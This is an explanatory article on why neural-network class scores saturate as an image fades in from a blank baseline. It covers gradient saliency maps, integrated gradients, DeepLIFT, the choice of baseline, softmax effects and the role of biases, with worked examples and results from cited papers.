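# Saturation of neural network predictions along the path from a blank image to the input

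## The gradient, the path from a blank image, and integrated gradients

In image classifiers, saturation is the flattening of the model's score for a picture's class as the picture fades in from a blank image. The fade starts with a black image and raises every pixel in proportion until the photograph is complete. The score often jumps while the picture is still dark, then barely changes for the rest of the fade. This matters to anyone who wants to know which pixels produced a prediction. The method that takes the least compute is the gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the pixels, but people normally compute it at the finished picture, where the score barely responds.

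### What a classifier computes

An image classifier turns the numbers that represent a picture into one score per class. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is represented by 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness. Many of the networks in this literature have 1,000 classes because their developers trained them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network computes the scores through layers of simple arithmetic, mostly weighted sums, each followed by a nonlinear function. A very common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class gets the highest score for most of the labelled photographs.

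The raw class scores, or logits, can take any value. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. If S_c is the logit of class c, its probability is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where the sum runs over all classes k, so that the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. This has a side effect. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.73. Lower the other logit to −1 and that probability rises to 0.95, though the first logit never moved. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, kept to logits for this reason when they searched for the image with the highest score for a class: a search on probabilities can succeed by pushing the other classes down.

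### The gradient, and where it fails

For pixel importance, Simonyan and colleagues started from a model with no bends at all. In a linear model the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and the size of the weight w_i is a fair measure of how much pixel i matters. A deep network is not linear, but very close to any given image one can approximate it by a linear function, whose weights are the partial derivatives of the score. The partial derivative ∂F/∂x_i is the rate at which the score F changes when pixel i alone changes a little. The list of all these rates is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues computed the whole list in a single backward pass through the network, took for each pixel the largest absolute value among its three colours, and displayed the result as a picture, a saliency map. (They noted that Baehrens and others had done something similar in 2010.)

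These maps do carry information about where objects are. The same paper used them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, with an error of 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%, even though the network was never trained on object positions.

Still, a large derivative only shows that a very small change to a pixel would move the score. To measure what the pixel contributed, we have to compare the picture as it is with a baseline, a picture in which the pixel's information is missing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) recommends a baseline that conveys no signal and has a score near zero, and uses a black image when the inputs are images. An attribution then gives each pixel a number for its contribution to the output, relative to that baseline. In a linear model, the attribution of pixel i is w_i times its change from the baseline, so the gradient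 is all we need from the model. The gradient is no longer enough if the model's function has even one bend.

The example that Sundararajan and colleagues give has one input and one ReLU:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

For x below 1, ReLU(1 − x) = 1 − x, so F(x) = 1 − (1 − x) = x. For x of 1 or more, the ReLU outputs zero, so F(x) = 1. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, and the only feature must account for the entire rise. But the slope of F at 2 is zero, so the gradient gives that feature an attribution of zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, also gives 2 × 0 = 0.

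The repair is to average the slope over the whole way from 0 to 2 instead of reading it off at the end. The slope is 1 on the first half of the way and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. The input has moved by 2, and 2 × 1/2 = 1, exactly the change in the output. (Multiplying 2 by the slope of the rising part alone would give 2, which is twice the change there was to explain.)

Gradient times input can miss most of a change in output even when the curve is not completely flat at the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, uses the smooth curve 1 − e^(−5x) between 0 and 1 as an example. The output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input accounts for about 3% of the change. The average slope over the interval is 0.993, which accounts for all of it.

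### From one feature to a whole image

With 150,528 inputs, "the way from 0 to 2" becomes a straight line between two images. Write x' for the baseline and x for the input. The images on the line are

x' + α(x − x')

where α, the path position, runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, whose pixels are all zero, this is simply αx: at α = 0.2 one has the same photograph at a fifth of its brightness. The output curve is the model's score for one class along the line, g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x')).

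The slope of that curve is the directional derivative. When α grows by a tiny step dα, pixel i changes by (x_i − x'_i) dα, and this moves the score by the same amount times ∂F/∂x_i. Adding up the pixels, which is all that the chain rule does here, gives

g'(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) × ∂F/∂x_i

with every partial derivative taken at the image x' + α(x − x'). A flat output curve means that this sum is close to zero. It does not follow that the gradient is close to zero. Take F = x₁ − x₂ and let both pixels go from 0 to 1: the curve is flat throughout, yet the partial derivatives are 1 and −1 at every point. The two effects cancel.

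Integrated gradients (IG) keeps the terms of the sum apart, pixel by pixel, and accumulates each one along the path:

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

The attribution of pixel i is its change from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient along the straight path. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains that the first factor is the derivative of the path, the rate at which pixel i changes as α grows, though it is sometimes mistaken for an arbitrary scaling. A pixel with the same value in both images therefore gets an attribution of zero, however much the model depends on it. With a black baseline, for example, the black parts of a killer whale get zero attribution.

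Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. For IG it takes four lines:

Σ_i IG_i = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dα

= ∫₀¹ Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) ∂F/∂x_i dα

= ∫₀¹ g'(α) dα

= g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x')

The second line swaps a finite sum with an integral, the third rewrites the integrand as a directional derivative, and the last applies the fundamental theorem of calculus. ReLUs have no derivative at their corners, but this doesn't affect the result as long as the path crosses the corners only at isolated points.

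The attributions for a short sentence, unlike those for an image, are few enough to add up by hand. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) applies the method to a language model that, given "the shareholders claimed more", assigned a probability of 0.5307 to "than" as the next word. Here the path scales each word's vector from zero to its real value.

| | the | shareholders | claimed | more |
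| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 |
| Gradient at the full input | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 |

IG attributes most of the prediction to "more", as expected before "than". The gradient is tiny everywhere and has the wrong sign for "more". The IG attributions sum to 0.5322, slightly above the predicted probability of 0.5307. The exact sum is the predicted probability minus the baseline probability, which cannot be negative, so it could not exceed 0.5307. The excess must come from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps.

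Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature 1/2. From (1, 0), it gives 0 and 1, because only the second feature has changed. The path also affects the split. If x₁ is raised fully from (0, 0) before x₂ changes, the attributions are again 0 and 1. In all three cases they sum to 1, the change in F. Completeness therefore checks only the total, and a complete attribution can still be a bad guide to what the network does.

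### Where the method came from

The 2016 paper began with a photograph of a reflex camera. Inception, an image network with the 2014 GoogLeNet architecture, gave the right class a probability of 0.9938, but the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. To test whether the network relied on the background, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those regions and ran the image again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and most of the high-gradient pixels still lay off the camera. They concluded that the gradients had failed to identify the pixels the network relied on.

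They proposed taking gradients at scaled-down copies of the image, which they called interior gradients. For the camera image, these were much larger at low brightness, and there they fell on the camera itself. This fitted their plots of the network's output for thirty photographs, in which most curves had flattened by about α = 0.2. Integrating the interior gradients along the path gave the first version of IG for deep networks. They then compared IG with the plain gradient on 100 images with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. IG put a larger share of its attribution inside the box on 82 of the images, and its share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average across all 100. This is decent evidence that IG's maps look more sensible to people, but weaker evidence about the network, which, as they acknowledged, may well use an object's surroundings.

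The formula was used in economics before it was applied to networks. There, a cost-sharing rule divides the cost of a joint project among participants whose demands drive it. Suppose two towns share a waterworks, and their demands grow from zero in fixed proportion. At every moment, each town is charged for the extra cost caused by its own growth. The accumulated charges are called the Aumann–Shapley shares, after Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book. IG with a baseline of zero is the same calculation, with pixels in place of towns and the class score in place of the cost.

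The 2017 paper justified IG with axioms. The two main ones are sensitivity (if the input and baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution) and implementation invariance (two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions). The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as the ReLU example shows. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that among methods that integrate along a single path, only the one that uses the straight path always treats interchangeable features alike.

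The value of this uniqueness depends on whether one accepts the restriction to a single path. The Shapley–Shubik rule averages over many paths, switching features on one at a time in every possible order. It satisfies the other axioms too, but can give different answers. For the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives x₁ all the credit, while Shapley–Shubik splits it evenly. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reasonably concedes that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Its stronger argument against averaging over orders is practical. An image with 10,000 pixels has far too many orders to compute them all, and the partly filled images along the way may look unlike anything in the training data.

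### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) addresses the same difficulty without following a path. Its method, DeepLIFT, goes back to a 2016 preprint, *Not Just a Black Box*, which warned that gradients mislead where the local slope is zero. DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a reference input, which serves as the baseline, and records how much the value of each unit inside the network differs between the two runs. Working backwards from the output, it then divides each unit's difference among the units that feed into it, so that the shares always add up to that difference. At a ReLU, it replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input.

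Their example has two inputs and an output that equals the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At (1, 1) both partial derivatives are zero. Switching off one input doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to hold it at 1. A test that removes one feature at a time therefore misses the contribution, as the gradient does. The network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the ReLU's input falls by 2 and its output falls by 1, a ratio of 1/2. Each network input lowers the ReLU's input by 1, so each gets a credit of 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. Integrated gradients also gives each input 1/2.

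DeepLIFT's ratio rule and IG do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote one function as two different networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), the ratio rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and of 2 and −1 in the second. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the conclusion that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance. One table in Sarpong and Commey lists DeepLIFT with the ratio rule as having this property, but the example shows that it does not. Shrikumar and colleagues stressed that DeepLIFT has the advantage of needing only one backward pass, while IG needs a gradient at every step of the path.

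### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers often compare attribution methods using two scores that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced in *RISE*. The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant value, starting with those of highest attribution, and plots the class probability against the fraction replaced. A good attribution makes the probability drop fast, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, and here a larger area is better. Both tests run the model on damaged images that may be unlike any in its training data, so the probability can drop because of the damage as well as the loss of important pixels.

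## Plotting the output along the path and checking the gradient at the image

The gradient at the input image is a poor guide if the output curve is flat there, so the curve is worth plotting before relying on the gradient. This takes a few dozen runs of the model on faded copies of the image. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) advise users of integrated gradients to plot the output and the gradients along the path instead of relying on the final attribution alone.

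### Drawing the curve

The plot shows the score of a single class from α = 0 to α = 1, usually the class that scores highest on the original image. A different class may score highest when the image is very dark, so plotting the highest score at each α could mix scores from several classes in one curve.

When the predicted class is wrong, it helps to look at the correct class as well. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues compared the gradients for the predicted and correct labels on two photographs that their network had misclassified. One photograph showed two objects, and each label's gradients fell on its own object. They suspected that the network had detected both objects but ranked them in the wrong order. In the other photograph, the two sets of gradients looked much alike, and those for the predicted label, "mantis", fell on a cricket. This looked to them like a more serious fault,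 in recognition rather than ranking.

Next comes the grid of α values. An even grid wastes most of its points, because the rise often comes at very low α: with fifty steps of 0.02, only ten cover the stretch up to α = 0.2. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, show an example in which the logit already climbs steeply at α = 0.005, well inside the first of those steps. A workable grid has steps of 0.005 up to α = 0.1, of 0.02 up to 0.3 and of 0.05 from there to 1, which makes 45 images. If the score still leaps between two neighbouring points, add more between them. (The model should be in evaluation mode. In training mode some networks normalise each picture by averages over the whole batch, and a batch of faded copies has very odd averages.)

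At each α, record the logit, the probability and the size of the gradient. Both scores are worth having because a probability cannot exceed 1, so it flattens near 1 even if the logit goes on rising. For the size of the gradient, a good measure is the square root of the sum of squares:

‖∇F‖ = √( Σ_i (∂F/∂x_i)² )

The size of the gradient needs its own plot because it can stay large where the output curve is flat. A flat curve only guarantees that the pixels' effects add up to about zero, although Sarpong and Commey describe saturation as derivatives close to zero along long stretches of the path. For a photograph of a harvester on Inception-v3, a 2015 image network, Miglani and colleagues found that the gradient size spiked while the logit rose and stayed well above zero after the logit levelled off.

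A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's software library for machine learning, has working code for the whole procedure. Its weakness is the gradient plot, which shows the plain average of the derivatives over all pixels and colours, rescaled so that the lowest value on the path becomes 0 and the highest 1. Positive and negative derivatives cancel in this average, so for F = x₁ − x₂ it would be zero everywhere. The rescaling also sets the lowest point to zero even if the gradient never gets small.

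The same gradients also provide a check on the code. Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's total change, x_i − x'_i, and summing over all pixels gives the directional derivative g'(α), which should match the slope of the plotted curve at α. If it doesn't, the first thing to suspect is a mix-up of units, such as multiplying derivatives with respect to rescaled pixels by changes in raw ones.

At α = 1, the same sum shows how much of the prediction the gradient at the image can account for. Divide it by the total change in output:

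r = g'(1) / (g(1) − g(0))

If the output curve is a straight line, r is 1 and gradient times input accounts for the whole prediction. On the curve 1 − e^(−5x) from the previous section, r is about 0.03. A value near zero means that gradient times input leaves out nearly all of the prediction, but even a tiny gradient could still pick out the right pixels. Checking that takes a separate test, as in the reflex camera example below.

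### When zero is grey

In code, a "black" baseline is usually an array of zeros, but whether zeros are black depends on how the pixels are scaled. The Inception V1 network in the TensorFlow tutorial takes brightness values between 0 and 1, so zero is black. For many other networks, the average colour of the training pictures is first subtracted from the input, so an array of zeros is a picture in that average colour, roughly a mid-grey.

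Suppose that the preprocessing turns a brightness p into

z = (p − 0.45) / 0.225

With invented but typical normalization values, black (p = 0) becomes z = −2 and white (p = 1) becomes about z = 2.44. z = 0 corresponds to p = 0.45, which is grey.

This changes the path as well as its starting point. Multiplying z by α gives a picture with brightness 0.45 + α(p − 0.45), so increasing α raises the contrast, whereas in a fade from black it raises the brightness. At α = 0.2 the photograph is grey and washed out, with a fifth of its contrast. The blind spot of IG also moves, so that black pixels now receive attribution and mid-grey ones get none. Two people who both fade in "from zero" may therefore be plotting different curves. Miglani and colleagues call their zero baseline grey. Their harvester curve rises up to α = 0.33 and then stays nearly constant, but that value applies to a fade from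 grey, not from black.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, isolated the effect of the scaling. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they made a copy that takes the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted the constants in its first layer to compensate. The two networks give the same outputs and gradients for every digit. But IG produced different maps for them when the baseline was an array of zeros, because zero is black for the first network and white for the second. The maps agreed when the baseline was each network's lowest pixel value.

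Even that rule failed when they added a checkerboard pattern to the inputs instead of a constant, because the lowest value no longer represented the same picture. Defining the baseline as a picture and sending it through the same preprocessing as the photograph works for any shift of this kind, because both ends of the path shift by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same.

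Recent papers can still be unclear about the pixel values of their baselines. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes its baseline as "a black image (zero tensor)". A zero tensor is an array of zeros, which is black only under some pixel scalings, and the main text doesn't give the scaling. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which applies IG to a model that takes both pictures and text, is clearer because it specifies a black-image baseline in normalised pixel space. This could still mean either −2 or 0 in the example above, so it would help to give the actual number.

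### Thirty photographs on GoogLeNet

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues published the thirty curves that made saturation a standard concern in this literature. They picked photographs at random from ImageNet and plotted the probability of each one's top class on GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network, as the photograph faded in from black.

All thirty flattened eventually. At α = 0.2, where most of them already had, the picture is very dark: on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, no pixel exceeds 51. Some of the curves flattened even though they ended well below 1. This matters because the ceiling on probabilities would be the obvious explanation for a flat curve, and a curve that levels off far below the ceiling needs another one. (The logits flattened too, as did the layers inside the network.)

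GoogLeNet was both accurate and saturated, which surprised the researchers. Training adjusts the weights by following gradients, and saturated units are a well-known obstacle to it, so one might expect a good network to be free of saturation. They hypothesized that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well, when the input lies far from the boundary between classes.

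The thirty curves leave little doubt that flattening was common in this network. The estimate that they are flat from about 0.2 was made by eye, without a set threshold, and Miglani and colleagues later replaced it with a defined saturation point. Later curves also show that 0.2 does not hold for image classifiers in general.

### The reflex camera

Sundararajan and colleagues used the reflex camera to check whether the gradient at the image should be distrusted. They ranked the pixels by the sum of the absolute values of their three colour derivatives. When they blacked out the high-gradient regions outside the camera, the predicted probability of the camera label rose from 0.9938 to 0.9966, and they concluded that the gradient was at fault rather than the network.

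That rise is larger than it looks, because close to 1 a small change in probability can mean a sizeable change in the odds. The odds of "reflex camera" against all other classes rose from about 159 to 1 to about 291 to 1. So the blacked-out parts had, if anything, lowered the camera's score, unless the black patches themselves raised it. A map of absolute values cannot show this, because it displays pixels that lower the score the same way as pixels that raise it. The test also cannot distinguish a useless region from a redundant one. If the camera alone is enough to keep the score high, removing helpful surroundings would change little.

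At low α, the interior gradients fell on the camera. As α increased, a larger share fell on the region above it. The gradients were also far larger at low α, so Sundararajan and colleagues took those to be the main drivers of the prediction.

Each map shows only how importance is distributed over the pixels at one value of α, so the map at α = 1 looks as vivid as the one at low α even though it accounts for a tiny increase in the score. Anyone repeating this analysis can avoid the false impression by printing the gradient size beside each map.

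Walker and colleagues report a similar result for another ImageNet picture. They judged that the gradient at α = 0.02 alone gave an excellent explanation of the decision. At this α, the brightest possible pixel has a value of 5 out of 255, and a person would see a black rectangle. This raises the question of how the network's behaviour on such a picture relates to the photograph. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that images along the path generally lie outside the training distribution. Sundararajan and colleagues gave two answers. The first was that a network should cope with changes in brightness, since its training set presumably included some dark pictures. The second, which they labelled as speculation, was that scaling up the input gradually switches on the network's ReLUs, so the path passes through most of the events that contribute to the final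 score.

They also speculated that the network first recognises strong, distinctive patterns and then fine-tunes its prediction with weaker ones. They acknowledged that this sequence is an artefact of their procedure, because the network processes the finished photograph in a single pass, with no fading inside it.

### IG against the gradient on more images

One camera image is weak evidence, so the 2016 study compared IG with the gradient at the image in two larger tests. The first used 150 random photographs. For each method, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the 5,000 top-ranked pixels, 10% of the picture, 100 at a time. After every step they computed the average drop in the score up to that point. Samek and others proposed this measure, the area over the perturbation curve, in 2015. Larger values are better, unlike in the deletion test. The pixels that IG ranked highest produced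 the larger drop. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the damage itself may lower the score, which is also true of the deletion test.

The test also favours IG in a way the paper does not discuss. Blacking out a pixel that is already nearly black changes almost nothing. IG with a black baseline multiplies by each pixel's difference from black, so few of the 5,000 pixels it selects are nearly black. The plain gradient has no such factor, so gradient times input would have been a fairer comparison.

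Kim and colleagues have since made that comparison on ResNet18, VGG16 and InceptionV3, using three photo datasets. IG beat gradient times input on both the deletion and insertion tests in all nine combinations, so its lead doesn't come from the extra factor alone. The lead was modest for InceptionV3 on ImageNet, where the deletion areas were 0.116 for IG and 0.140 for gradient times input, and the insertion areas were 0.307 and 0.278.

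In the other 2016 test, which used hand-drawn boxes, IG put the larger share of its attribution inside the box on 82 of 100 photographs. The photographs were chosen at random from those that met two conditions. The boxes had to cover less than two thirds of the picture, since otherwise most of the attribution would fall inside them anyway. Blacking out the boxes also had to lower the score significantly, to ensure that the score depended on what was in them.

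If the two methods were equally good, a split as lopsided as 82 to 18 would almost never happen by chance. It is less clear what the split means, because the network may also use an object's surroundings. For a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, for example, IG marked pixels on the leaf as well. The second condition only partly resolves this, because it shows that the object mattered but doesn't rule out that its surroundings did too.

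They acknowledged that they had found no perfect way to evaluate an attribution and had spent a lot of time looking at attribution maps, a process they called "prone to interpretation and cherry-picking". They had compared integrated gradients only with the gradient, not with DeepLIFT or similar methods. They also named two limits of any attribution that gives each feature a single number. It cannot show that two features matter only in combination. And if two features usually occur together, the model may rely on either one, so a faithful attribution can look arbitrary to a person.

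### Curves with other shapes

A jump followed by a long plateau is common but far from universal. The table lists the curves for which the sources give a position.

| Network | Inputs | Score | Baseline | Nearly flat from | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 30 photographs | probability | black | α ≈ 0.2 for most | Sundararajan and colleagues |
| Inception V1 | a fireboat | probability | black | α ≈ 0.6 | TensorFlow |
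| Inception-v3 | a harvester | logit | grey | α ≈ 0.33 | Miglani and colleagues |
| Molecule network | about 25 molecules | probability | all features zero | α ≈ 0.9 | Sundararajan and colleagues |
| LSTM language model | 20 passages | probability | word vectors zero | close to α = 1 | Sundararajan and colleagues |

The fireboat's curve keeps changing three times as far along the path as the curves for most of the thirty photographs, even though GoogLeNet and Inception V1 are the same architecture. It is also another curve that levels off well below 1, ending at a probability of about 40%. An average for the network therefore can't replace a plot for the specific picture being studied.

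The molecule network predicts whether a molecule will be active against a given biological target, such as a protein, which helps chemists search for drugs. Its inputs are zeros and ones that record the type of each atom and the bond or distance between each pair. Scaling them by α = 0.5 gives something like half a carbon atom, which no real molecule contains. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the network can still process such an input because its operations treat all inputs as continuous numbers. The network's output was flat only over the last tenth of the path, from about α = 0.9 to 1. The gradient at the full input is taken within that tenth, so even a short plateau can make it unreliable.

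In this application, IG also exposed a problem in a variant of the network with a single convolution layer (a layer that combines each atom's features with those of its neighbours). It gave several carbon atoms exactly the same attribution, 0.0043, although their neighbours differed. The architecture caused this, because with only one such layer the network treated all atoms of the same type alike if they had the same number of bonds of each kind. The network still predicted well, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

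The language model is an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text word by word. Sundararajan and colleagues scaled the vectors of the first ten words in each of 20 passages and plotted the probability of the next word. Nearly all the curves started near zero, varied in the middle and flattened only close to α = 1. One started above zero, and the word to predict in that case was the placeholder for words outside the model's vocabulary. This is the model whose gradient gave "more" a tiny value of the wrong sign when it predicted "than".

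This can happen even when the prediction isn't confident, as in their other sentence. "ual" appears twice in it, and the model gave the second "ual" a probability of only 0.0062. IG attributed 0.0042 of that to the first "ual", more than to any other word. The gradient was below 0.0001 for every word and ranked "after" above "ual".

Some curves for images are not smooth either. Kim and colleagues show one, for a flat-coated retriever on InceptionV3, that spikes along the straight path and ends at a probability of 0.52. On a coarse grid, such spikes can be missed or mistaken for the main rise. Averaging also hides them. In *IG2*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) plot probability curves averaged over 100 samples for each of three datasets, one of photographs, one of handwritten digits and one of questions. If each of the 100 curves jumps at a different α, their average rises gradually even though none of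 them does.

The image networks in the table and the three in the main tests of Kim and colleagues all have designs from 2014 or 2015. Newer classifiers are often vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and can combine information from any two of them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) applies gradients and IG to both vision transformers and convolutional networks. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), whose experiments include the transformer Swin-T, warns that saturated gradients will dominate IG when the path crosses a long plateau. But as of October 2026 there seems to be no published output curve for a vision transformer, so it is an open question whether these models have such a plateau and where it begins.

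## Finding where the flatness comes from

A flat output curve can come from the softmax or from the layers before it. Training may also contribute by pushing inputs far from the boundary between classes, but it only sets the weights, so its effect must appear in the softmax or in those layers. Plotting a different score removes flatness that comes from the softmax but may not remove flatness that comes from the layers.

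### The softmax

Let F_k be the logit of class k, S_k its probability, and t the class on the plot. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log S_t = F_t − log Σ_k exp(F_k)

The gradient of the left side is ∇S_t / S_t. On the right, the gradient of the second term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability. So

∇S_t = S_t (∇F_t − Σ_k S_k ∇F_k)

The sum still includes class t. Moving that term out of it gives

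∇S_t = S_t (1 − S_t) (∇F_t − Σ_{k≠t} q_k ∇F_k)

where q_k = S_k / (1 − S_t) is the share of class k in the probability left over for the other classes. Miglani and colleagues isolate the factor S_t(1 − S_t) by ignoring the other classes' terms, but the last line shows that it multiplies the whole gradient.

The factor peaks at 0.25, when S_t is 0.5. When S_t is 0.9938, the probability of the reflex camera, the factor is about 0.006, so the same logit gradients produce a probability gradient 40 times smaller than at the peak.

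Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, 999 of the logits stay at 0, and the target logit rises linearly from 0 to 20 as α goes from 0 to 1. The target class's probability is then S_t = exp(20α) / (exp(20α) + 999), and its slope with respect to α is 20 S_t(1 − S_t).

| α | Target logit | Probability | Slope of the probability curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 0.011 | 0.2 |
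| 0.35 | 7.0 | 0.52 | 5.0 |
| 0.58 | 11.6 | 0.991 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.999998 | 0.00004 |

The probability passes 1% at α = 0.12, 50% at 0.35 and 99% at 0.58, so it is nearly flat over the last two fifths of the path, even though the logit's slope never decreases. With a threshold of 90%, the saturation point is 0.46 for the probability and 0.9 for the logit. The ratio r from the previous section, the slope at the input divided by the total change, is 0.00004 for the probability and 1 for the logit.

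In this example the other logits have no gradient, so the probability gradient is the logit gradient times a positive number, and both rank the pixels in the same order at any given α. The softmax only makes the gradient smaller. That doesn't matter for a map made at a single α, but it matters for IG, which adds up gradients over the whole path, so points with smaller gradients contribute less.

To check for this source, plot the log-odds:

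log(S_t / (1 − S_t)) = F_t − log Σ_{k≠t} exp(F_k)

Their slope is the slope of the probability divided by S_t(1 − S_t), so the shrinking factor is gone. If the log-odds keep rising where the probability is flat, the softmax is the source. (Compute them from the logits, because a computer may round a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1.)

The shrinking factor cannot explain the plateau in the TensorFlow fireboat example, because the probability there is about 40%, which makes the factor 0.24, almost its maximum. Either the logits have stopped changing or the logits of competing classes are rising along with the fireboat's. For example, two classes can both stay at 50% while their logits rise at the same rate.

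### The layers before the softmax

GoogLeNet's logits flattened as well as its probabilities, and Sundararajan and colleagues looked for the same flattening inside the network. For thirty random photographs and a series of layers, they compared the layer's activations (the outputs of its units) for the faded photograph with those for the original. They measured the straight-line distance between the two lists of activations and the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. All the plots flatten as α increases. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance is below 0.01 for α above 0.6, which means the angle is at most about 8 degrees.

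The cosine figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because cosine distance ignores length. If a network's activations grew in exact proportion to α, the cosine distance would be zero along the entire path even though the network never saturated. The straight-line distance is the better test because it would fall to zero at a constant rate in that case.

Networks like that exist. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, its bias. Take the biases away and scale the input by α. The weighted sums scale by α, a ReLU passes the factor on because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for positive α, and so do average and maximum pooling, which summarise neighbouring units. Layer by layer, the factor reaches the logit:

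F(αx) = αF(x)

The output curve from a baseline of zeros is therefore a straight line. Differentiating both sides with respect to x_i and cancelling α shows that ∂F/∂x_i has the same value at αx as at x. The average gradient along the path is then the gradient at the input, and

IG_i = x_i × ∂F/∂x_i

In a ReLU network without biases, the logits cannot flatten, and gradient times input gives the same answer as IG while computing only one gradient. This holds only when the path starts at an array of zeros. If zero represents grey and the path starts from black, the path no longer simply scales the input, and the logit curve can bend.

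Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved this result in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* and tested how much accuracy networks lose without biases. They trained three networks on ImageNet, each with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient times input and IG.

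| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference from IG with biases | Difference from IG without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain without biases come from approximating the integral. Removing biases lowers accuracy by at most about 1.5 points, which surprised Hesse and colleagues, though they still advise checking the loss for each new network. They also lowered the contrast of the test photographs. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply, but the bias-free version's did not change, because lowering the contrast multiplies all its logits by the same α and leaves their order intact. Its probabilities still change with α. A bias-free network could produce the logits in the worked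 example above, with 999 at 0 and one at 20α, so its probability curve can still go flat.

With a 90% threshold, a straight logit curve has its saturation point at 0.9. Miglani and colleagues, who also used a baseline of zeros, found average saturation points of 0.28 for Inception-v3, 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for VGG-19, so something in those networks must keep the logit from rising linearly as the input is scaled up.

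### Biases

The one-input example 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has two biases, both equal to 1, and they are what makes it flat beyond x = 1. An identity in Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, extends this to any ReLU network:

F(x) = Σ_i x_i ∂F/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j ∂F/∂b_j

where the b_j are all the biases. With a baseline of zeros, the first sum is g'(1), the slope of the output curve at the input. If the curve is flat there, the first sum is zero and the bias terms make up the entire logit. In the one-input example at x = 2, the outer bias gets 1 and the inner one gets 0.

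This gives a check that needs no extra runs, because the backward pass that computes the pixel gradients can also return the bias gradients. Summing b_j ∂F/∂b_j within each layer shows which layers supply the part of the logit that the pixel gradient leaves out. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) confirms the identity numerically to within rounding error and notes that the network must be in evaluation mode, since dropout would otherwise switch off different units on each pass.

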